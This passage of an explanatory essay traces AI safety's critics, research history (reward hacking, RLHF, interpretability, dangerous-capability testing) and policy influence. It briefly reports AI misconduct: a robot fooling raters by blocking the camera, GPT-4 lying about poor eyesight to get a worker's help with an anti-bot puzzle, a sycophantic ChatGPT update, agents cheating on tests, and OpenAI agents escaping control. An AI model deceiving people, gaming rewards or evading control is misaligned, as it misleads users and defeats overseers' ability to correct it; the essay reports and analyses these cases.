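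- The warnings flatter those companies, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors reply

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to their meaning. It warns about biased training data, environmental harm and readers who mistake fluent text for a sign of understanding. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, though Google said she had resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

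The four authors were unhappy that the letter used their work as support. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they accused its signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and called longtermism a dangerous ideology. They listed three harms that the letter ignored: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a huge scale; synthetic media, which reproduced old prejudices, was spreading; and a few people were gaining too much power.

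Their most important argument was that people who talk about a chatbot as a mind will blame the chatbot when it does harm, whereas "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The four wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as content moderators with post-traumatic stress and artists whose work companies had used. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

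The reply was a little unfair to the letter, which did warn of economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy", in a passage the four authors quote. But the letter put the disruption in the future, while they were complaining about harms that had already happened. Their list of harms has held up better than their dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as hype, since AI systems now beat people at many kinds of skilled work. Yet false information was still the more widespread worry when AI Impacts surveyed researchers at the end of 2024.

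That spring, Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Ethics researchers had been complaining about remarks like this. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The title of *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a scholarly response to the editorial, sums up the usual counterargument that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

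### TESCREAL

In April 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a much broader attack in the journal First Monday. They argued that so many people were trying to build AGI because of a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

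Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes how the argument runs. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to "improve" people within a generation. They place the TESCREAL ideologies in the second wave and say that these share four things: 

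- a common descent from transhumanism, along with many of the same members
- a nearly religious expectation of paradise or doom
- discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ
- great influence, paid for by technology billionaires.

Their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Globaia's digest of the paper covers the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. It also covers Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, among the possible dangers, though Bostrom thought other developments would overtake this one. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list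 in 1996.

According to Gebru and Torres, people who promise an AGI utopia and people who fear an AGI apocalypse share a basic outlook, in which AGI is the most important thing in the world. They argue that a company that calls its work "safety" can keep building AI systems while avoiding blame for the harm those systems do. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

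Critics of the TESCREAL concept mostly object to the grouping. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, said that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who is not a member of the movement, called the concept "highly polemical" and said that it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging. James Hughes, the transhumanist whose 2002 strategy document Gleiberman used as evidence, co-wrote a piece that called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory.

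The groups did share people and offices in the early years. But effective altruism also descends from Singer's argument about famine and from GiveWell's spreadsheets, and Huxley influenced neither. An idea's ancestry also doesn't show whether it is true. Galton, for example, invented regression, which researchers who study discrimination use every day. The genealogy doesn't explain the companies' behaviour well either, since the prospect of enormous profits would be reason enough to build AGI.

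The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. In the abstract, Gebru and Torres write that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry, but nobody can list the requirements for a system that is supposed to do everything. Developers respond by testing for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but those tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Russell and Yudkowsky make much the same complaint. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems for specific purposes instead, and if everyone did so, nobody would build a superintelligence.

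### What frightening headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public worry in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

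Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. A post on LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that, because they measured what people felt after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a participant can say she is very worried about everything on the list, since worrying more about one item doesn't require her to worry less about another. A legislative committee with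 ten days for hearings, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to give less to one issue when it gives more to another. Concern about superintelligence could therefore divert money and legislative time from present harms even if it doesn't make people worry less about them.

### Where the money would have gone

Philanthropists expected to spend about $1.8 billion on AI safety in 2026. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on how AI affects people in areas such as jobs, education and democracy. The two sums cover different sorts of work, but an organisation with more money can hire more people to talk to journalists and officials.

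The funding gap doesn't show that AI safety took money from AI ethics. The movement's donors chose AI by comparing it with malaria, factory farming and pandemics. If Moskovitz had never heard of superintelligence, his money would more likely have gone to bed nets than to research on biased hiring software. Spending on AI safety therefore left less money for other causes, but poor people and animals probably lost more of it than AI ethics researchers did. The two fields compete more directly for researchers. A computer science student who is good at interpreting neural networks could use the skill in either field, and AI safety organizations can offer her a fellowship and a much better salary.

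### Two research communities

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a list of keywords followed by a language model to select the 6,442 about safety or ethics. Classified by keyword, 2,874 of these were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both.

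They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. 83.1 per cent of the links joined authors in the same camp. A few people provided most of the connections between the camps, and 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors.

Most of the concentration in the second figure arises because some people write many papers with many colleagues, as in any field. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent still carried 52.9 per cent of the chains. Some other results also point to a milder divide. Just over half of the researchers in the network counted as "mixed", because their papers included keywords from both lists. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics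 pairs, less than the 21.5 per cent expected by chance but slightly more than the 15 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs.

The study's keywords for safety include "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "out-of-distribution", so many of the safety authors may have no opinion about superintelligence. The study shows that the two groups of researchers mostly write with their own colleagues, but not that either group took anything from the other. Ethics papers slightly outnumbered safety papers, but 1,349 of the papers came from two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness, so safety was probably well ahead at the general ones. The overall count is therefore weak evidence against the idea that safety has crowded out ethics.

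Roytburg and Miller call the divide a schism. Bender had rejected that word as ahistorical in 2023, arguing that the two groups were never one field.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) question the division by examining what peer-reviewed safety papers are about. They searched two large databases in November 2023 for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed the references of 11 influential papers to find more. From nearly 2,800 candidates they kept 383 and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail on blurred pictures or wrongly labelled data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and only some papers in that group discussed existential risk.

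Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs to the same tradition as aviation safety and that people shouldn't equate it with preventing extinction. They worry that equating the two puts off researchers who care about safety but don't expect superintelligence, and leads people who reject forecasts of superintelligence to resist safety measures in general.

The review is a useful corrective, but its method made the result likely. A search for "robust" will return many papers on robust classifiers, whose authors may never have called themselves safety researchers. The review also mostly leaves out preprints, company reports and LessWrong, where people who worry about superintelligence publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review shows that a broad field of safety engineering exists, but not how much of the attention and money it gets.

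### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, has made a more moderate case. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. It makes three objections. Forecasters treat AGI as something that will happen to society, when people could decide whether to build it. Longtermists multiply guessed probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives, and the result looks more precise than it is. The calculation also looks neutral because everybody opposes extinction, but it gives no weight to rights or dignity, which are hard to express as numbers.

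Loi and his co-authors conclude that the two sides can't have a real dialogue, because longtermism "is designed to override" every present concern. This fits Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic, but not Hinton or Bengio, who fear for people now alive, or a funder such as Coefficient Giving, which has deliberately divided its money among different moral outlooks. A better argument is that the calculations leave out some long-term effects of present harms. Violations of human rights, for example, could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against some later threat to everyone. That chain of events is no more far-fetched than many stories about misaligned AI, but it gets less attention because it is harder to model.

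They also argue that fear of superintelligence suits AI companies, whose profits are safe as long as AI stays controllable and won't matter if uncontrolled AI kills everyone. A company can therefore fund research on the distant danger and lose nothing, while a law against discrimination would cost it money now. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is today, because OpenAI has stopped training its most capable models after its agents escaped, and halting training is expensive. LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, thinks they are terrible marketing.

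As an example of political influence, they describe a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators in charge of a series of forums on AI policy. The placement gave the movement access, but only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

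People on the safety side have a more basic answer to all these critics, which is that calling something a distraction assumes it matters less than whatever it distracts from. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, legislators ought to spend a lot of time on it, and if the chance is one in a million, Gebru's irritation is justified. The claims about money and legislation therefore depend on the technical dispute over how large the risk is, even though they seem separate from it. The claim about blame doesn't depend on that dispute, because a company should answer for its hiring software whatever the chance of extinction.

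### Measures that both camps backed

"Stochastic Parrots" had made a number of the pause letter's recommendations in 2021, including that developers should watermark synthetic media and record where it came from, and its authors agreed with those parts of the letter. Loi and his co-authors accept that companies are right to test whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

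The two camps have also taken the same side on legislation. In April 2023 Gebru joined the AI Now Institute and others in urging the European Union not to exempt general-purpose models from its AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute was also lobbying for. In 2025 groups from both camps opposed a plan in Congress to bar American states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

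Researchers could share tools as well. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the methods safety researchers use to look inside a network could help auditors find out why a model treats some groups worse than others. They also propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists manipulation and treats groups fairly.

Cooperation gets harder when a measure helps with one problem and worsens the other. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that companies should publish how they design their models so that outsiders can hold them to account. Someone who fears that terrorists or rival labs will copy a dangerous system has a reason to want some of those details kept secret. Conversely, licensing the most powerful models might prevent a disaster but could also leave a few large companies in control of the technology.

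## How did the movement's concern change what AI researchers work on?

Before 2016, a machine-learning researcher who accepted the argument about superintelligence had few experiments to run. MIRI, for example, was working on the mathematics of ideal agents. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a badly designed learning system could cause an accident, and proposed experiments on each that researchers could run on existing systems. Its running example was a robot that cleans an office.

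### Five problems for a cleaning robot

| Problem | What the robot might do | The older worry |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route | An optimiser ruins whatever its objective leaves out |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | "Wireheading", in which a system takes control of its own reward signal |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's phone, because it can't ask about every object | People can't check everything a very capable system does |
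| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Some mistakes are impossible to undo |
| Distributional shift | Clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked in a factory | A system that passed its tests fails somewhere new |

Side effects show how the worry became something a student could program. An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for any change the robot makes to the room:

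*total reward = reward for the task − weight × (difference between the room now and the room at the start)*

But this robot would also try to stop other people from changing the room. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, though standing still is not harmless when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Or they could penalise the robot for its ability to do damage, so that it doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But that penalty might lead it to smash a vase so that it could no longer break it later. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a later set of simulated worlds for testing such ideas, including one where an agent must cross a room without doing anything irreversible.

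The six authors were hard to dismiss as outsiders. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, and Amodei had recently built speech-recognition systems with Andrew Ng at Baidu. John Schulman of OpenAI had designed a widely used training algorithm. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They also wrote that people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions".

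They had ties to the movement, however. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were the three friends Karnofsky had relied on for his forecast that year. The paper thanks Karnofsky, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead for discussions, and Christiano had a grant from the programme that Musk's gift paid for.

Other researchers soon adopted the list. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied it to programs that improve by selection, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used it to introduce the subject. But the list left out much of what had frightened people. None of the five problems is about a system that behaves well to avoid correction, and resistance to being shut down is mentioned only in passing. Like the open letter of 2015, the list made it easy for people with no opinion on superintelligence to take part, but as a result much of the new work had little to do with the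 original worry.

### Learning what people prefer

A year later came a method that was meant to help with oversight, and it turned out to be enormously useful. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and their co-authors included Amodei and Shane Legg. They cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger that a system's objective will differ from what people want. Nobody can easily write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can say which of two attempts looks better. The method uses such comparisons in three steps:

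1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
2. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to score clips so that the ones people preferred get higher scores.
3. The system practises by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. People then compare clips of its new behaviour, and the steps repeat.

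The reward model turns scores into predictions with this formula:

*probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))*

The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. If people choose A nine times out of ten, training pushes the gap towards 2.2, which gives 90 per cent. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Because people make careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71.

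The method needed surprisingly little human effort. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's announcement also described a failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people comparing the clips rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object.

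### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summaries of online posts in 2020. In early 2022 it used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. For InstructGPT, people first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same procedure.

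By then the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it soon became an ordinary part of machine learning. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on LessWrong, finds 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025.

### Did it make AI safer, or easier to sell?

Some people in AI safety regard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one of the field's worst mistakes. They argue that it turned language models from awkward research tools into products, which attracted investors and intensified the race to build more powerful AI. They also argue that it hides the danger, because a model trained to give answers that raters approve of may still have goals nobody intended.

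Christiano answered such criticism in January 2023, arguing that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because simpler techniques, such as imitating good answers, worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. He also argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could develop ones that would work on smarter systems. But he warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. If he was right that imitation would have worked nearly as well, RLHF also did less than people think to improve chatbots' behavior.

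The most systematic evidence on whether pleasing people is a form of safety came from inside the field, in a study led by the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the center's term for presenting ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety. The study combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen tests of ability into one capability score per model, then measured how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical.

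Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 conversations, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for one of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1 per cent. For comparison, tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Measures of how well a model satisfies people were therefore largely measures of how capable it was, and a company could improve its "alignment" score by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues also report the objection that these benchmarks measure "business alignment", because the preferences mostly concern tasks such as summarising documents and completing code.

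These results are about the tests, so they don't show that RLHF fails to reduce harm. The models also varied widely in size, which tends to raise correlations, and two equally capable models might still differ greatly in honesty. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues published MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when it has no reason to lie. More capable models scored higher on factual accuracy but not on honesty, so MASK did measure something that doesn't automatically improve with capability.

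The models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, but developers have continued to have trouble when they train models to win approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

RLHF has made chatbots more helpful and better at refusing harmful requests, which is a real safety benefit. But it has probably done more to improve products than to solve the long-term problem Christiano had in mind. It hasn't solved that problem because it depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad.

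### Looking inside models and testing them for danger

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. If they succeeded, people might be able to catch a system that was only pretending to behave well. Olah has been the field's best-known advocate, at Google, then OpenAI and then Anthropic. In "Circuits", a series begun in March 2020, he and his colleagues traced how small groups of artificial neurons recognise things such as curves. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 34 preprints on this kind of work in 2020 and 657 in 2025. It also finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. If that is even roughly right, companies and universities must have paid for most of the research.

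Interpretability is now the largest area of safety research at the main conferences, but its value is disputed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods. Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability work in late 2025, though start-ups such as Goodfire are still trying to build businesses on it.

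Testing models for dangerous abilities has closer ties to the movement. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. In 2022 Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, started a project there to test whether models could act on their own in harmful ways. Her team tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. In one exercise, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker's help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The project became METR in 2023. Transformer reports that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and that Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. By 2026 METR was important enough to investigate the Hugging Face attack and to examine private data at Anthropic.

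METR also helped develop the idea behind company safety frameworks, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will need if it finds them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Their weakness is that each company writes its own rules and can change them. OpenAI's April 2025 revision says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

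### How much AI research is about safety?

The answer depends on what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They point out that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers talk about their field.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy helped to found, defines AI safety broadly. Topics in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which have little to do with superintelligence. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output rose by 312 per cent over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.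 According to ETO's *AI safety* page, American organisations contributed to 21 per cent of the articles from 2019 to 2024 and Chinese ones to 12 per cent, but America's output grew by 66 per cent and China's by 365 per cent. The movement is small in China, so it probably wasn't responsible for most of the growth there.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrower definition and covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It finds 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026, and their share of accepted papers grew more than 25-fold. The three conferences accepted roughly 2,700 papers in 2019, so the share rose from about a third of one per cent to more than 8 per cent. The increase was especially rapid between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release.

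Leading institutions publish even more safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the generative-AI research of large companies and leading American universities. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or about 12 per cent, as dealing with safety or reliability. Company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems such as bias once the products were in use.

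Safety research has no leading journal, and all these counts miss many of the preprints, company reports and forum posts in which it appears. Transformer quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when models change so quickly. Companies also leave some of their research unpublished. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher said the company had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

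### How the field checks its beliefs

The issue of *First Monday* that carried Gebru and Torres's attack on TESCREAL also included a less hostile study of the safety community. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how the community develops and passes on its beliefs, focusing on online forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and then reads safety papers on the forums that influenced her choice of career. The same community has given her the reason for the work, advice on how to enter it and much of the evidence that it matters.

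Recruiting students and training them to see the world in a certain way explains how the beliefs spread, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since other sciences do the same. The community does sometimes pay people to disagree with it. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI, though the fund collapsed two months later. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found them more divided than an outsider might assume.

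The bigger problem is that people outside the community seldom check its results. In 2023 David Krueger asked safety researchers why they didn't publish at ordinary conferences. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2025 that studies of "scheming" AI could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language, when scientists read too much into chimpanzees' gestures, hoping that the animals could talk. Summerfield's group took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments.

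In July 2026 Keivan Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, proposed eight principles for safety research in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that most AI research shows what a system can do on average, while safety research has to show what it will not do even in the worst case, which is much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries, researchers need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for once in a million, about three million. These figures also assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. The principles include independent verification, a clear account of what remains uncertain, and different levels of disclosure for dangerous information.

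For a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The last result is a weaker criticism than it seems, because new papers come out before anyone has had time to replicate them, and Navaie had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers. He also classified the papers alone, but he plans a larger study with a second coder. That study will be more useful if it also looks for replications published after the papers.

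### What would have happened anyway?

*Concrete Problems* reviews earlier research, which partly helps answer this question. Engineers had studied distributional shift and safe exploration for years, and any company that sells a self-driving car or a medical classifier has reason to worry about both, so this research would have happened without effective altruism. Much less research existed on side effects and reward hacking. The movement probably got people to study these earlier, but developers would have had to deal with reward hacking anyway once their agents started cheating on tests.

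The movement's effect on RLHF is harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues cite much earlier work on learning from people's ratings and rankings, and describe their main contribution as making it work with deep learning. Somebody would probably have applied the method to chatbots once chatbots could make money. But the people who first did this work were mostly worried about alignment, and they started years before there was a product to improve. The movement therefore probably made the method arrive sooner, perhaps by a year or two, though that is only a guess.

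Researchers also wanted to understand neural networks before the movement took an interest. The effort to reverse-engineer them in detail owes more to Olah and to companies where fear of misaligned AI was common. The work most plausibly credited to the movement is testing whether a model can deceive people or escape control. Few customers would have paid for this in 2022, and hardly anyone else was doing it. Governments would probably have tested eventually whether models could help with weapons and hacking, but without the movement they might have started later and with fewer people who knew how.

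The conference figures suggest that safety work has since spread beyond the movement's institutions. Five of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 in 2026. The number of linked papers rose thirtyfold, while their share fell from more than half to about 16 per cent. Some of the other researchers may have chosen the subject because the movement had made it respectable, but counting acknowledgements cannot measure that influence.

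MIRI's research on the mathematics of ideal agents would almost certainly not have existed on the same scale without the movement, but few machine-learning researchers took it up. In 2024 MIRI shifted its focus from research to communications and policy.

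## How did the movement's concern change public debate and government policy?

Open Philanthropy was funding policy work in Washington well before MIRI turned to it. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, with Jason Matheny as its first director. The centre studied subjects such as AI and China, and some of its staff went on to government jobs. Hardly anyone outside Washington noticed this work until ChatGPT came out and legislators needed advice about AI.

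### Fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's money, pays specialists in AI and biosecurity to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on congressional committees that would help write any AI law. Critics told him that the fellows would steer Congress towards a focus on distant catastrophes and towards licensing rules that suit the biggest labs. Horizon said that it had no policy agenda and didn't direct the fellows' work.

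Outside groups have funded congressional fellows for decades. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund another set of AI fellows. Politico established who paid the Horizon fellows and where they worked. It is much harder to tell what the fellows changed, because an adviser mainly influences which problems a busy office hears about.

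The movement's influence is easier to trace in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Politico reported that staff of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had helped draft such provisions. Matheny was by then RAND's chief executive, and Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination, privacy and jobs, on which civil rights groups and unions had lobbied. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

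### The summit and the safety institutes

In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023, and his government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. Its chairman was Ian Hogarth, an investor in Anthropic who had recently written that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce took advice from Bengio and Christiano and worked with the Center for AI Safety and the testing project that became METR.

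On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The movement supplied much of the expertise, but only a government could get American and Chinese ministers to sign a joint declaration. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups called the summit a missed opportunity because it had excluded the people already affected by AI.

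Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the United States set up its own institute. The American institute made Christiano its head of AI safety in April 2024. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

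The institutes were still operating in 2026, though companies chose what to share with them. A British government spokesperson said in September that Britain's institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the movement, had not shared its latest model with any security body outside the United States.

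### California's bill

The movement's first big legislative fight was over California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, submit to outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

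The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode and a Californian group that campaigns on economic security. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, LeCun, Ng and several Democrats in Congress opposed it, mostly because they expected it to hurt open models or thought the federal government should make the rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

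Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, that a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid, and that the bill did not consider where people would use a system. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The new law kept the disclosure that the movement's groups had supported but dropped the liability, because it does not require developers to take reasonable care.

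### The accelerationists

By then the opposition had a philosophy called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began on Twitter in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism's name. Its best-known advocate posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Accelerationists believe that technology and markets make life flourish and that people should speed up both, especially AI.

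Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave these ideas money and a wider audience. In June 2023 he compared the campaign for AI rules with Prohibition, which had the support of sincere Baptists and of bootleggers who wanted to profit from it. He thought the sincere believers in AI risk were likewise helping companies that wanted protection from competitors. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies, and argued that slowing AI would cost lives that AI could have saved.

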